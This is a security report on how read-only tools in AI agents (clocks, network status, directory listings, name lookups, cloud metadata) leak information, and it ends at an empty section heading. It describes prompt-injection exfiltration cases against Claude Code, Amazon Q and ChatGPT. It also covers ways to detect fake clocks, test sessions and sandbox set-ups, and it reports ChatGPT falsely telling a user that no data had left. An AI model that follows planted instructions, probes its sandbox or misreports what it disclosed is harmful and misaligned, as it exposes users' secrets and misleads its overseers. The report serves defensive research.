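# Information Leakage Through Read-Only System Functions in AI Agents

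## What read-only tools are and why they run without approval

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It chooses an action, software carries the action out, and the model reads the result before choosing again. The request to the software is a tool call, and the text or data that comes back is a tool return. The operator, the person or organisation that deploys the agent, decides which tools it has. Some tools send email or delete files, while read-only tools only report information, such as the time, the state of the network or the names of the files in a folder. Operators often let an agent use read-only tools without asking anyone, because the calls change nothing. The returns can still disclose facts about the machine, its owner and its purpose that the operator never decided to share, which is the leakage this report covers.

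Suppose a user asks an agent whether to take an umbrella to lunch. The model picks a weather tool and sends it the location, New York. The tool returns a temperature of 72°F and the words "partly cloudy", and the agent advises leaving the umbrella at home. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of a widely used standard for connecting agents to software, uses this call and result as an example. Its example of a tool that needs no input returns the server's current time.

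### Integrity and confidentiality

Security engineers distinguish integrity from confidentiality. Integrity means that nobody alters a system or its data without permission. Confidentiality means that nobody learns what they have no permission to know. Reading someone's diary without permission violates confidentiality but not integrity, because the diary is unchanged.

Marking a tool as read-only means only that it doesn't modify anything, so it can still reveal sensitive information. For example, a sample tool in the Model Context Protocol specification returns the name and email address of every user of a system, and its author could truthfully mark it as read-only. Error messages can also reveal information. If a tool rejects a departure date because it is in the past and includes today's date in the error, the agent learns the date without calling a clock, even though the request failed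 and changed nothing. The specification recommends passing such errors to the model so that it can correct its request. Withholding the clock tool therefore may not prevent an agent from learning the date.

Calls also send information out to the service being called. The weather lookup gives a city to whoever runs the weather service. Even a call with no input can identify the software that made it. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) states that, under the July 2026 revision, the calling software should identify itself in every request and the server should identify itself in every result. The revision also lets developers copy chosen inputs into message headers, so that network equipment can route requests without opening them. The specification warns against doing this with passwords, access keys or personal data, because the equipment along the way can see the headers.

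### The four tool hints

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP developer kits. In MCP, a server offers tools, and a client in the application that runs the agent calls them. Since March 2025, server developers have been able to attach four yes-or-no hints to each tool. A blog post a year later explained what the hints mean, their defaults and the client behaviour they might support (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

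| Hint | Question | Default | Example of what a client may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | Does the tool leave its environment unmodified? | false | If true, skip the confirmation dialog |
| destructiveHint | If the tool modifies things, can it destroy as well as add? | true | If true, show a warning first |
| idempotentHint | Is it safe to repeat the call with the same inputs? | false | If true, retry after a failure |
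| openWorldHint | Does the tool deal with outside entities? | true | If true, check the output for untrusted content |

By default, a client should treat a tool without hints as one that writes, may make destructive changes, is unsafe to repeat and reaches the outside world. Many servers ship without hints, and clients differ in how strictly they follow these cautious defaults. The July 2026 list of changes has no entry on the four hints.

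No hint covers what information a tool's output might disclose. The closest is openWorldHint, which does concern output, but it addresses the risk of hostile text coming in. A server author who follows the project's advice for a local clock or directory lister would set readOnlyHint to true and openWorldHint to false. Both labels are accurate, and together they put the tool in the most lenient category the hints allow. Proposals for hints about sensitive data exist only as drafts.

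A read-only hint can also be false, because the server's author writes it and nothing in it stops the tool from deleting files. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked during the original review what a client could do with a flag that it could not trust. The compromise was to call everything a hint and let each client decide how much weight to give it, with the rule that clients must treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, the documentation for one official developer kit, says that clients should never base decisions about tool use on hints from untrusted servers. But the project's own post concedes that most clients treat any server the user has installed as trusted, so they usually accept its readOnlyHint.

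The read-only hint mostly affects the confirmation dialog, which the post describes as the most common use of hints today. A client may approve a read-only tool automatically but ask the user before running a destructive one. In *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary*, Vaughan (2026) writes that Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, bases approval decisions on the hints. PAIML's programming course *Type-Safe Tool Annotations* teaches that a read-only tool is "safe to call speculatively", meaning before anyone knows whether the answer will be needed.

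Running read-only tools without approval is hard to reconcile with the standard's own principles. The November 2025 revision (Model Context Protocol, 2025) requires the host application to obtain explicit consent before invoking any tool, with no exception for reads. The 2026 text on tools recommends that a human always be able to deny a call. A client that skips the approval dialog can satisfy the 2025 rule only if approving a server once counts as consent to everything the server does later.

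### The case for letting reads through

Lin and Milani Fard (2025) state the underlying assumption outright in *A Context-Aware LLM-Based Action Safety Evaluator for Automation Agents*, which describes a checker that rates the danger of an agent's planned actions. A language model first sorts the actions into read-only ones and the rest. The checker then executes the read-only actions at the start of the plan on the user's own machine, where the design assumes full administrator rights. From the first action that isn't read-only onwards, the checker executes nothing, and a language model makes up plausible results instead.

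The listed assumptions include "Read-only operations are considered safe". The reason given is that such operations can run many times without altering the environment, which addresses integrity but not confidentiality. According to the same page, reads can still leak passwords and access keys or serve as reconnaissance for a later attack, and even a list of the busiest programs could help a malicious user who wants to shut them down.

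The assumption is still understandable, because agents and their safety checks need facts about the real machine. Lin and Milani Fard describe a user who wants to stop the five programs that use the most processor time. A simulated tool with no view of the real machine invents five programs, and the safety check then judges the invented ones. A coding agent also needs real readings, since it cannot find the file it has to repair if it cannot list a directory. How much real readings improve the checker is less clear than the paper's abstract suggests. On a benchmark of 162 cases, the evaluator's accuracy rose from 54.9% to 73.5% when it received a risk description written by GPT-4. The component that wrote the description could not yet take readings from the machine as input, so the comparison measures only the effect of the description.

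The other argument is approval fatigue, the tendency of people who must approve every step to approve without looking. If an agent reads forty files to change one, approving forty harmless reads would train the user to click through the next request, even if it deletes something. The Model Context Protocol post includes no measurements of this, but it reports that developers of autonomous agents treat confirmations as friction and rely on a sandbox instead, a restricted environment that limits which files, processes and networks a program can reach. Read-only access is itself a common precaution. GitHub offers a read-only mode, and about 17% of users switch it on.

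These are good arguments for letting most reads run without approval, but they don't cover whether the data returned is harmless. An operator who accepts them gives up some confidentiality so that the user can focus on the calls that can break things.

### Metadata, side channels, covert channels and fingerprints

People often confuse four terms that recur in accounts of how a seemingly harmless result can disclose information. A law firm's file server can illustrate all four.

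Metadata is data about data or activity, as opposed to its content. For a contract on the server, the name, size and date are metadata, and the clauses are content. A directory listing consists of metadata that the firm's software is designed to produce.

A side channel is an unintended path by which a system's observable behaviour reveals protected information. For example, a server might refuse every request for a confidential document but take slightly longer to refuse when the document exists, and the delay reveals that it exists. Unlike the directory listing, the delay was not designed to provide information.

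A covert channel needs a deliberate sender. The firm's policy forbids two programs on the server from exchanging messages, so one varies how busy it keeps the shared disk while the other measures how quickly the disk responds. The physical effect is a delay, much as in the side channel, but here one program causes the delay in order to send a message.

A fingerprint is a set of readings that together single out one machine, user or environment. Thousands of servers share the firm's time zone, thousands run the same operating system version, and many have any given program installed, but perhaps only one has the whole combination. The readings may come from ordinary metadata or from a side channel. Fingerprinting is one case of compositional inference, which is drawing a conclusion from several results when none of them supports it alone.

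### The same calls as reconnaissance

MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, lists these reads under Discovery. This category covers what intruders do to learn about a system and its internal network before deciding how to act, often using tools that come with the operating system. It has separate entries for checking the clock, checking the network and listing a directory.

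| Function | ATT&CK technique | What an intruder obtains |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the clock | System Time Discovery (T1124) | Time and time zone |
| Checking the network | System Network Configuration Discovery (T1016) | Addresses and settings; in a sub-technique, whether the machine can reach the internet |
| Checking the network | System Network Connections Discovery (T1049) | Connections to and from the machine |
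| Listing a directory | File and Directory Discovery (T1083) | Names and locations of files, which help decide what to attack |

Even the system clock can help an attacker. According to Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *T1124 System Time Discovery*, a time zone can suggest where the victim is, and knowing the time lets malicious code wait until a chosen date. MITRE ATT&CK's *File and Directory Discovery* (2017, last revised May 2026) lists hundreds of malicious programs, groups and campaigns that have searched files and directories. One program, Woody RAT, collects each file's name, type, owner, size, permissions and timestamps. In one campaign, the attackers had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, search the victims' systems for sensitive data. According to the entry, preventive controls cannot easily stop the technique because it abuses ordinary system features.

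The catalogue lists these calls because their results can help an intruder, but administrators and harmless programs also make them all day. Defenders therefore look at context instead of treating every directory listing as an attack. MITRE ATT&CK's *Behavior-chain, platform-aware detection strategy for T1124 System Time Discovery* (2025) is designed to detect an unusual process that queries the time, optionally followed within a short window by scheduled or delayed execution. The strategy for directories flags listings outside a user's normal workflow. These rules probably work poorly for agents, because such calls are part of an agent's normal workflow.

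### Three harms

Suppose an agent is tidying an operator's files and comes across a folder named after a company that the operator secretly plans to buy.

The model's working text now contains information that nobody intended the agent to get. No outsider has seen it yet, but it can affect whatever the agent does next.

The agent might also look the company up on the web to be helpful, which would send the company's name to a search provider. No attacker is involved, and the search is itself a read-only call. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that clients show users a tool's inputs before sending them, to prevent malicious or accidental leaks. A client that skips the approval dialog for read-only tools may well skip this check too.

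An outsider may also steer the agent into doing either. Language models follow instructions they find in content, and they cannot reliably tell a user's instructions from those an attacker has planted in a web page or email. The Model Context Protocol post describes a demonstration in which researchers combined a malicious calendar entry, a calendar server and a tool that runs code. It also discusses what the programmer Simon Willison named the "lethal trifecta", three capabilities that together leave an agent open to data theft: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with the outside. Vaughan reckons that the current hints correspond to two of the three. In any case, a label on a single tool cannot express the risk, because it depends on which tools share a session.

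The harms need different remedies. Blocking outgoing traffic would keep the company's name from the search provider, but it would not stop the agent from learning the name, which requires only access to the data.

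## What clock readings reveal

An agent that calls a clock tool might get back "7 October 2026, 14:30:05.214, UTC+05:45, up 2 hours". This output contains four readings: the date and time, the offset from Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), the resolution (a thousandth of a second), and the uptime, or time since the machine last started. Many clock tools return only the date, time and offset, but an agent that can run its own programs can often get all four.

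### Date, offset, resolution and uptime

A model can use the date to work out how much time has passed since its training cutoff, the point at which its training data ends. A model with a January 2026 cutoff can infer from the reading above that its training data lacks about nine months of events, including new versions of the software it is working on. Operators usually want the model to make this inference, since otherwise it may treat old facts as current. The date can also be evidence of whether a session is a test, which a later section covers.

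The UTC offset in a clock reading suggests a region. UTC+05:45 is the standard time of Nepal and no other country, but most offsets are less informative. In winter, UTC+01:00 covers large parts of Europe and Africa. Two readings from different seasons can narrow the region further. For example, London and Accra share an offset in January but not in July, because Britain moves its clocks forward and Ghana doesn't.

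The offset describes the machine's settings, though, and the user may be somewhere else. Administrators commonly set servers to UTC regardless of location. In that case, the times of the user's messages may reveal more than the offset. If messages arrive between 13:00 and 21:00 UTC from Monday to Friday all summer, it is reasonable to guess that the user works office hours in New York, although someone in São Paulo who starts work at ten would produce the same pattern.

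A clock's resolution, the smallest step by which it advances, can help identify the software behind the clock. Kohno, Broido and Claffy (2005) found in *Remote Physical Device Fingerprinting* that every real Windows XP machine they tested advanced one of its internal clocks ten times a second. A program that imitated Windows XP machines advanced the same clock only twice a second, which was enough to distinguish the imitations from real machines.

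A short uptime means that the machine started recently, as a sandbox does when an operator creates a new one for each task. A laptop that has been up for 19 days is more likely to be somebody's own computer. But the uptime an agent reads may belong to a different machine. Many sandboxes are containers, which separate programs but share the core of one operating system, and that core doesn't keep every reading separate. *ContainerLeaks*, by Gao, Gu and colleagues, identified many status files that showed a container information about the whole host machine, and confirmed some of these leaks on five commercial cloud services. In a common container set-up, the uptime is also the host's, so it may reveal a good deal about which physical machine the sandbox runs on but little about when the sandbox started.

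### Boot time as an identifier

Uptime changes every second, so it is no use as an identifier by itself. Subtracting it from the current time gives something that stays fixed until the next restart:

boot time = current time − uptime

If an agent reads the clock at 10:00:00 on Monday 5 October and finds an uptime of 26 hours, the machine started at 08:00:00 on Sunday. If the uptime in another session is 80.5 hours at 16:30:00 on Wednesday, that machine also started at 08:00:00 on Sunday. The two sessions probably ran on the same machine, even if they had different users and account names. An agent with a stored memory may be able to compare the two sessions, as may an outside service that receives the readings from both.

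A matching boot time is stronger evidence when more boot times were possible. Each bit of information halves the number of equally likely possibilities. A boot time known to the second has 2,592,000 possible values in a 30-day window, so it carries at most log₂(2,592,000), or 21.3 bits. Rounding it to the hour leaves 720 values and at most 9.5 bits.

Both figures hold only if boot times are spread evenly over the 30 days, and real ones aren't. In a university computer lab that Kohno and colleagues studied, the administrators tended to restart machines around eight in the morning. If a company restarts all its servers at three o'clock one Sunday after an update, a boot time rounded to the hour is almost useless for identifying which server it came from.

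How well a boot time identifies a machine also depends on how many machines there are. *Everywhere All at Once* (Zhao, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) examined three data centres for Google Cloud Run, a service that runs customers' programs, and counted at least 1,702 host machines in the largest. If those hosts had started at times spread evenly over 30 days, the chance that a given host shared its boot second with any other would be about 0.07%. If boot times were rounded to the hour, a host would share its value with 2.4 others on average.

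Zhao and colleagues used boot times to tell these hosts apart, even though the service's default sandbox hid the host's uptime. Their program instead read a processor counter that starts at zero when the machine boots and advances at a fixed rate, so dividing its value by the rate gives the uptime. They rounded the resulting boot time to about a second and combined it with the processor model to form a fingerprint. They used these fingerprints to learn how Google distributed programs across machines, which helped them place their own programs beside a chosen victim's. In all three data centres, they reached at least one of the victim's running copies with 100% probability. In one case, their programs occupied 904 hosts at once, at an estimated cost of 23 dollars.

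Shao, Nazari and colleagues (2025), in *Bit of a Close Talker*, assume that servers can be reliably identified, and cite clock measurements as one way to do it. An operator who removes uptime from a tool's output protects the boot time only if the agent cannot run a program that reads the processor directly.

### Clock skew

Even two clocks of the same model run at slightly different speeds. *On Reliability of Clock-skew-based Remote Computer Identification* attributes this to manufacturing, which is not precise down to the atomic level. The difference between the time a clock shows and the true time is its offset (a different quantity from the time-zone offset above). If R(t) is the clock's reading at true time t, then

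offset(t) = R(t) − t

and the clock's skew is the rate at which this offset changes. Engineers give skew in parts per million (ppm), or microseconds gained or lost per second. A clock that runs fast by 50 ppm gains 0.00005 × 86,400 = 4.32 seconds a day.

Kohno and colleagues showed that a distant observer could measure a machine's clock skew without the machine's cooperation. Most operating systems at the time could stamp each outgoing internet packet with a reading from an internal clock. The observer compares these stamps with the packets' arrival times. If the stamps advance by 1,000.05 seconds while the observer's accurate clock advances by 1,000, the sender's clock has gained 0.05 seconds, a skew of 50 ppm.

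The network delays packets by varying amounts, so two packets are not enough. For each packet i, let xᵢ be the time since the first packet on the observer's clock and wᵢ the same interval according to the packets' timestamps. The observed offset is yᵢ = wᵢ − xᵢ, and the slope of yᵢ against xᵢ estimates the skew. Delay makes a packet arrive late, which can only push its point down. The researchers therefore fitted a line αx + β that lay on or above every point and as close to the points as possible on average, and used its slope α as their estimate of the skew.

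One test estimated the clock skew of 69 apparently identical PCs in a university lab for 38 days. The estimates ranged from about −6 to 49 parts per million (ppm) across the machines, while the gap between a single machine's highest and lowest daily estimates averaged 0.71 ppm. Some of the PCs were easy to tell apart, but others weren't. A laptop kept the same skew to within 0.67 ppm when it connected through different kinds of network on both coasts of North America.

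Kohno and colleagues estimated from a two-hour recording of traffic on an internet backbone link that an observer could learn at least six bits of information about a machine from its clock skew. Six bits are enough to sort machines into 64 equally likely groups, which helps narrow down which machine it is but is far from enough to identify it uniquely.

Skew was more useful in combination with uptime. The researchers recorded traffic on one link twice, eight days apart, and anonymised the addresses in the first recording. They then paired machines whose uptime had grown by eight days, give or take five minutes, and whose traffic matched on two other settings. This method, which amounts to comparing boot times, produced 4,613 pairs, of which 58% were correct. When they also required similar skews and used them to correct the uptimes, the number of pairs fell to 2,170, but 88% were correct.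 So boot time alone was wrong quite often in real traffic, at least with a ten-minute window, and adding skew, a second weak reading, removed most of the errors.

Clock synchronisation limits the method less than one might expect. Many machines regularly correct their clocks against a reference over the network, but on the systems that Kohno and colleagues tested, this changed the clock that users see and not the skew of the clock that stamps packets. Virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share one physical machine, were harder to fingerprint. Five of them on one server had skews above 400 ppm that also varied over time, so they had no stable fingerprint, although such strange readings suggest that a machine is virtual. One laptop's skew also changed under Windows when the laptop switched to battery power. All of these results come from systems that are now two decades old.

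An agent with an ordinary clock tool cannot easily measure clock skew. If the tool shows whole seconds, a 50 ppm skew takes 20,000 seconds, about five and a half hours, to shift the reading by one second, and the agent also needs a trustworthy outside clock to compare against. Leaking the boot time is the more practical risk in most sessions.

Skew does affect the boot-time calculation. Zhao and colleagues note that a processor's counter usually runs slightly faster or slower than its labelled rate, by up to a few megahertz. On a two-gigahertz processor, an error of one megahertz would shift the calculated boot time by about 43 seconds for every day of uptime. An observer has to correct for this to match machines to the second over several days.

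### Timing as measurement

A program can time an operation by reading a precise clock before and after it. The duration can act as a side channel because it can depend on things the program has no permission to see. A computer keeps recently used data in fast storage called a cache, so if a shared file loads unusually quickly, something on the machine probably used it a moment ago. If a fixed calculation takes longer than usual, another program is probably competing for the processor.

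A clock tool alone is poorly suited to timing short operations. A language model may take a second or more to produce each tool call, so the gap between two readings is mostly the model's own delay. Reading from a processor's cache instead of main memory saves less than a millionth of a second, which would be hard to detect within that gap. The risk is much greater when the agent can run code, because one program can take both readings with only the operation between them. The processor counter that Zhao and colleagues read requires no special permission. Some tools also report how long each call took, which gives the agent a duration without a clock.

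Making the clock coarser limits what a program can measure but doesn't always prevent useful measurements. With a clock that shows only whole seconds, a program can count how many small calculations it completes each second, and a drop in the count suggests that something else is busy. Cached data is harder to detect this way because the first read brings the data into the cache, so repeated reads can't show whether it was there before. Browser makers limit the precision of their timers because of measurements like these, as a later section describes.

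*From Colocation to Exfiltration* (Zhao, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated a leak between customers on the public Cloud Run service, although cloud companies had doubted that such attacks work outside the laboratory, where an attacker must first land on the victim's machine and then pick out a signal from everyone else's activity. *Exploiting and Mitigating Information Leakage at the Container-Kernel Interface* (Dipta, Marin and Gulmezoglu, 2025) reports leaks that persist even in hardened containers and let a program detect its neighbours and identify what they are running. These results establish that the information can be measured, but they are weak evidence about what an agent would do during an office task, because specialists developed the techniques specifically for these attacks.

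### Frozen and false clocks

To prevent such leaks, an operator might freeze the agent's clock or set it to a false date, but this hides the true date only if nothing else in the environment reveals it. Suppose the clock shows 1 March 2025, but a file in the working folder has a last-modified date of 20 September 2026, so one of the two dates must be wrong. The agent then tries to connect to a website whose certificate, the digital document that proves the site's identity, is valid from 1 September to 30 November 2026. If the site is working normally for everyone else, the true date is probably between 20 September and 30 November 2026. Because the clock is set to a date before the certificate becomes valid, the connection may well fail with an error that includes the dates.

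Logs and web server responses also contain timestamps. A frozen clock is even easier to notice, because two readings will be identical even if the agent ran a ten-minute job between them.

Kohno and colleagues give an example of how hard it is to falsify time consistently. They tested honeyd, a program that makes one server look like many computers, for instance to attract intruders. Two standard scanning tools could not distinguish 200 of these imitation machines from real ones. Comparing clocks did distinguish them, because the imitations' clocks all ran at nearly the same rate, unlike those of the 69 real PCs in the lab. After hearing of this, honeyd's author gave each imitation a random clock skew, but this fixed only the clocks that timestamp packets. The imitations' system clocks stayed closely synchronised with one another and ran far too fast.

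Clocks and dates also disagree for innocent reasons. Files unpacked from an archive often keep their old dates, and the clock of a virtual machine resumed from a saved state may be behind until it synchronises. Some administrators choose the wrong time zone. A mismatch is good evidence that some date is wrong, but much weaker evidence that anyone meant to deceive the agent.

### What language models do with the time

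Evidence on how language-model agents use clocks is recent and limited, and the main experiments concern usefulness, not leakage. In *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave five models a simulated clock tool and a stored conversation about an appointment, such as a medical check-up that requires fasting. The user then returned either before the appointment or one or four months after it and asked how to plan the evening.

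The four models that showed their reasoning called the clock in 93.5% of cases when the request didn't include the date and in 17.9% when it did. The fifth model called it once in 42 attempts. An operator who leaves out the date to withhold it from a model therefore has to deal with the clock tool as well.

The models were also good at comparing the clock with dated records, the same step that exposes a false clock. In 342 of 346 responses where the appointment was over and the four models had the current date, the reasoning noted that the appointment date had passed. Yet 120 of the 346 final answers treated the appointment as still to come, including 116 whose reasoning had noted that it was over.

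Su and colleagues present this as a failure to act on what the model has worked out, and it certainly is one when a user is told to fast for a check-up that took place last month. The failure also matters for leakage, because someone who reads only an agent's answers may badly underestimate what the agent has inferred from a clock. The conversations were synthetic and in Chinese, and an automated judge scored most of the results, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other settings.

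Models seem to be worse at judging what elapsed time implies. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) asked people whether an agent should repeat a lookup after a given delay or answer from what it already had. It then scored models on how well they matched people's clear-cut choices, with random guessing scoring 50%. Without timestamps, the models did about as well as guessing. With a timestamp on every message, none scored above 65%. Special training helped, and newer models may do better.

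Future agents may not need to call a clock. *ChronoState* (2026) studies supplying elapsed time to a model through a channel outside the visible prompt. If operators adopted this design, a session transcript would no longer show all the timing information the model received.

Neither Su and colleagues nor Cheng and colleagues set out to test whether an agent would calculate a boot time, recognise a machine from an earlier session or guess a user's country. An agent could probably do the arithmetic. A boot time takes one subtraction, and four of the five models that Su and colleagues tested answered at least 69 of 70 explicit date questions correctly. How often an agent would do that subtraction without being asked is still unknown.

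## What network status and name lookups reveal

When a download fails, an agent may call a network status tool to find out how its machine connects to others. The readings below are from a fictional bank's server.

| Field | Reading | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Host name | fraud-build-02 | The machine builds software for a fraud team, which probably has another like it |
| Private address | 10.40.3.17 | The machine is on an internal network |
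| Name-search domains | eu-central-1.compute.internal and corp.harbourbank.example | It runs in Amazon's Frankfurt region, for Harbour Bank |
| Routes | Internet traffic uses one gateway, and traffic to 10.80.x.x uses another | There is a link to a second private network, perhaps the bank's offices |
| Neighbouring machines | 10.40.3.20 and 10.40.3.21 | Two other machines share the local network |
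| Open connections | Port 5432 at 10.40.7.9 | The machine is using a PostgreSQL database |

The name-search domains reveal the most in this example. A machine adds these endings to short names, so that a program can look up "payroll" and reach payroll.corp.harbourbank.example. The first ending, which Amazon's cloud assigns by default, includes the region. The second contains the bank's name. Google's default ending includes the customer's project ID, which may describe the work.

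A host name is free text, and how much it reveals varies widely. A laptop's host name often contains its owner's first name. Docker, a common program for running containers, gives each container a random host name by default, which reveals little except that the machine is probably a container. Host names also go out of date when administrators repurpose a server.

A private address such as 10.40.3.17 is weak evidence of which organisation a machine belongs to. Internet standards reserve about 17.9 million addresses for internal use, and every organisation can reuse all of them, so many unrelated machines have the same address. A public address is stronger evidence, because public registries list the organisation that holds it. An agent on a private network usually has to ask an outside service for its public address, which also reveals the address to that service.

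Routes and neighbour lists show how the network is laid out. The route to 10.80.x.x reveals that a second network exists, even if the agent never contacts it. Neighbour lists usually include hardware addresses, and the first half of a hardware address often identifies the manufacturer, so a list from an office may reveal a printer or a security camera. Open connections are the best guide to a machine's role because they show what it is doing now, regardless of its name.

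### What failed connections reveal

An agent can also learn about a network from how its connection attempts fail. "Connection refused" normally means a machine at that address answered and rejected the request. A timeout means nothing answered, often because a firewall, which filters traffic, dropped the request without replying. "Network unreachable" usually means the agent's machine has no route to the destination. "Name not known" means the agent's machine could not find an address for the name, so it never tried to connect. If a service asks for credentials, it is running and reachable.

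Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, Amazon's cloud service for running AI agents, shows how much these errors can reveal together. Its Code Interpreter tool runs programs that an agent writes. *Resource management*, part of the Amazon Web Services (AWS) documentation, describes the tool's three network modes. Public mode gives access to the internet, Sandbox mode gives limited access to Amazon's own services, and VPC mode connects the tool to a virtual private cloud, a private network that the customer controls.

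In *AWS Bedrock AgentCore*, Gebala (2026) ran similar checks in every mode on 26 April 2026. In Public mode, outside lookups and connections succeeded.

| Check | Sandbox mode | VPC mode, no lookup filter | VPC mode with a lookup filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an outside name | Name not known | Address returned | Name not known |
| Connect to an outside site | Name not known | Timed out | Name not known |
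| Connect to Amazon's storage service | Connected | Timed out | Timed out |
| Connect to the AgentCore service | Network unreachable | Connected | Connected |

No two columns are the same, so an agent that knew these patterns could run the four checks and tell which set-up it was in. Most of the evidence would come from failures. For example, adding the lookup filter changed the error for an outside site from a timeout to an unknown name, so the new error is a sign of the filter. In VPC mode, a successful lookup also showed that Gebala had set up a private connection to the AgentCore service, because the service's name resolved to an address inside his own network.

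If each check had three possible results, four checks could produce 3⁴ = 81 patterns, or at most log₂(81) = 6.3 bits of information. The real figure is lower because the checks depend on one another. For example, when the lookup of an outside name fails, a connection that uses that name fails too.

Timeouts can also mislead an agent because they have several possible causes. Gebala's first three attempts to run code in VPC mode timed out because his own firewall settings lacked a rule. The later timeouts in the table occurred because his network had no path to the internet. A crashed server produces the same message. An agent therefore learns very little from a single timeout and needs several contrasting results before it can say much about the firewall.

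### Cloud metadata services

Virtual machines in a cloud often start as identical copies, so the software on each one has to look up its own settings. Cloud providers run a metadata service for this, which answers requests at a fixed address that programs can reach only from inside the machine. A plain read can return the machine's identifier, region and network details, as well as details of the customer's account. If the customer has attached a role (a set of permissions to use other cloud services) to the machine, another plain read can return temporary credentials for that role.

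The older form of the service requires no password because it is designed to let every program on the machine use the machine's identity. This is a poor fit for agents, since a stranger's web page may have influenced what an agent's programs do. Leaking credentials is also more serious than leaking the other readings, such as the region, which only helps someone guess where the operator does business. Anyone who holds the credentials can do whatever the role permits until they expire.

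Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined the metadata service in AgentCore, where each session runs on its own small virtual machine. A plain read returned the credentials of the session's role. Other entries contained an encryption key's identifier and an address for uploading logs to Amazon's storage service.

The researchers inferred from the upload address that the machine could probably look up names, because it had to reach the storage service to upload logs. Sandbox mode was documented as having no outside access, but when they looked up an unrelated outside name, it worked. They also sent the storage service a malformed request, and the error message contained another identifier, which led them to the number of an internal Amazon account. Amazon replied that all this was expected behaviour, that the identifiers did not belong to customers, and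 that the upload address worked only for logging.

Session tokens are the main protection Amazon has added to metadata services. A program must first obtain a token, using a type of web request that ordinary page fetches don't use, and then include it in every read. This blocks many cases of server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a web application to fetch an address the attacker chooses. The attacker usually controls the address but not the type of request, so the application never obtains a token.

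An agent's web-fetching tool is open to the same trick, since its purpose is to fetch addresses supplied by others. If the tool can make only plain reads, the token requirement keeps it from reaching the credentials. But an agent that can run code can request a token like any other program. Unit 42 makes the same distinction. The lack of tokens was a serious weakness in the part of AgentCore that hosts the agent's own software, but it only made the credentials easier to fetch in Code Interpreter, which exists to run arbitrary code.

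Since 14 February 2026, newly deployed AgentCore agents have accepted only requests with tokens. The code and browser tools accept requests with or without tokens by default, except apparently in accounts that were new to the service at that date. In April, Gebala tried a read without a token in Sandbox mode and was asked to authenticate, but the address that issues tokens was still reachable.

### Why a lookup sends a message

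Programs find machines by name through the domain name system (DNS), which translates names such as example.com into numerical addresses. A lookup sends data out of the machine, even though it seems like a pure read. The machine sends the name to a server called a resolver, which usually belongs to the local network or the cloud provider. If the resolver has no recent answer stored, it queries other servers, ending with the one responsible for that domain. Whoever runs that last server can record the name.

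A name lookup can disclose information by accident. Suppose the agent that found the folder named after a takeover target checks whether that company's website is working. The resolver's owner can then see the domain name. The company's own DNS server may also receive a query from the operator's network or cloud provider. In Unit 42's test, the receiving server logged an IP address that public records linked to Amazon in Ashburn, Virginia. Web searches and page requests disclose more, and a later section covers what outsiders can infer from them.

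Lookups can also be used to send data out deliberately. The owner of a domain can receive lookups for any name under it, including names that don't exist, so a name can contain text from a private file. Each part of a name can hold up to 63 characters, which is enough for a typical password. The text reaches the owner even if the owner sends no useful answer or the agent ignores the reply. Answers can carry data too, so an attacker can also use lookups to send instructions in.

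A sandbox that blocks internet connections may still allow name lookups. The program only has to reach the resolver, which forwards the query. Many ordinary network checks also begin with a lookup, so when an agent tests whether a named site responds, the name may leave the network even if the test fails.

Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes a leak through name lookups in the environment where ChatGPT ran code. OpenAI had blocked direct connections to the internet, but lookups still worked. The researchers built a custom version of ChatGPT that acted as a doctor, and a user uploaded laboratory results to it. The researchers' server then received the patient's identity and the model's medical assessment, and the user saw no approval request.

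When the user asked whether the data had gone anywhere, ChatGPT answered that it had not. Check Point Research says the model gave no warning because it operated as if its environment could not send data out. A model's statement that it has disclosed nothing is therefore unreliable if the model doesn't account for lookups leaving the sandbox. OpenAI had already found the underlying problem itself and finished deploying a fix on 20 February 2026. The Hacker News (2026) reported no evidence that anyone had exploited the problem maliciously.

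### Claude Code's list of safe commands

Claude Code normally asks the developer before running a command. In early 2025, it could read files in the current project and run commands from a built-in list that Anthropic considered safe, all without asking. Embrace The Red's *Claude Code*, a post on a security researcher's blog, reports that the list included four network tools that could send lookups. The researcher had Claude search the list for commands that an attacker could abuse.

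In the demonstration, the researcher hid instructions in a source code file. When Claude Code analysed the file, it followed the instructions, took a secret from another file and checked whether a hostname containing the secret was reachable. The developer saw no approval request. Claude refused the researcher's first, more direct attempts but complied when the wording was less direct.

The researcher reported the flaw on 26 May 2025, and Anthropic reported it fixed on 6 June. Its number in the public catalogue of software flaws is CVE-2025-55284. *CVE-2025-55284 Detail*, the entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), attributes the flaw to "an overly broad allowlist of safe commands". GitHub scored its severity at 7.1 out of 10, which counts as high, and NVD added no score of its own. According to the NVD entry, reliable exploitation required a way to put untrusted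 text in front of the model. This is not very hard, because developers use the tool to read other people's code.

Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer* describes nearly the same flaw in Amazon's coding assistant. The assistant's code classified commands as read-only, modifying or destructive, and it classified a common reachability check as read-only. The label was accurate, but it let the assistant send an outgoing message without approval.

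The researcher reported this on 5 July 2025, and on 29 July Amazon released a version that asks for confirmation. The researcher predicted in the blog post that Amazon would not publish an advisory, but it did in October. That advisory, AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025), gives a milder account than the blog. According to the advisory, a developer had to accept a suggestion that included the command, and the lookups could send out "metadata". In the blog's demonstration, the developer only asked for an explanation of a file, and the lookup carried a line from a file of secrets.

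Both companies could fix these flaws by removing a few commands from a list. Users would then get more approval requests for routine network checks, which would add to the approval fatigue that such lists are meant to reduce.

### The dispute over AgentCore's Sandbox mode

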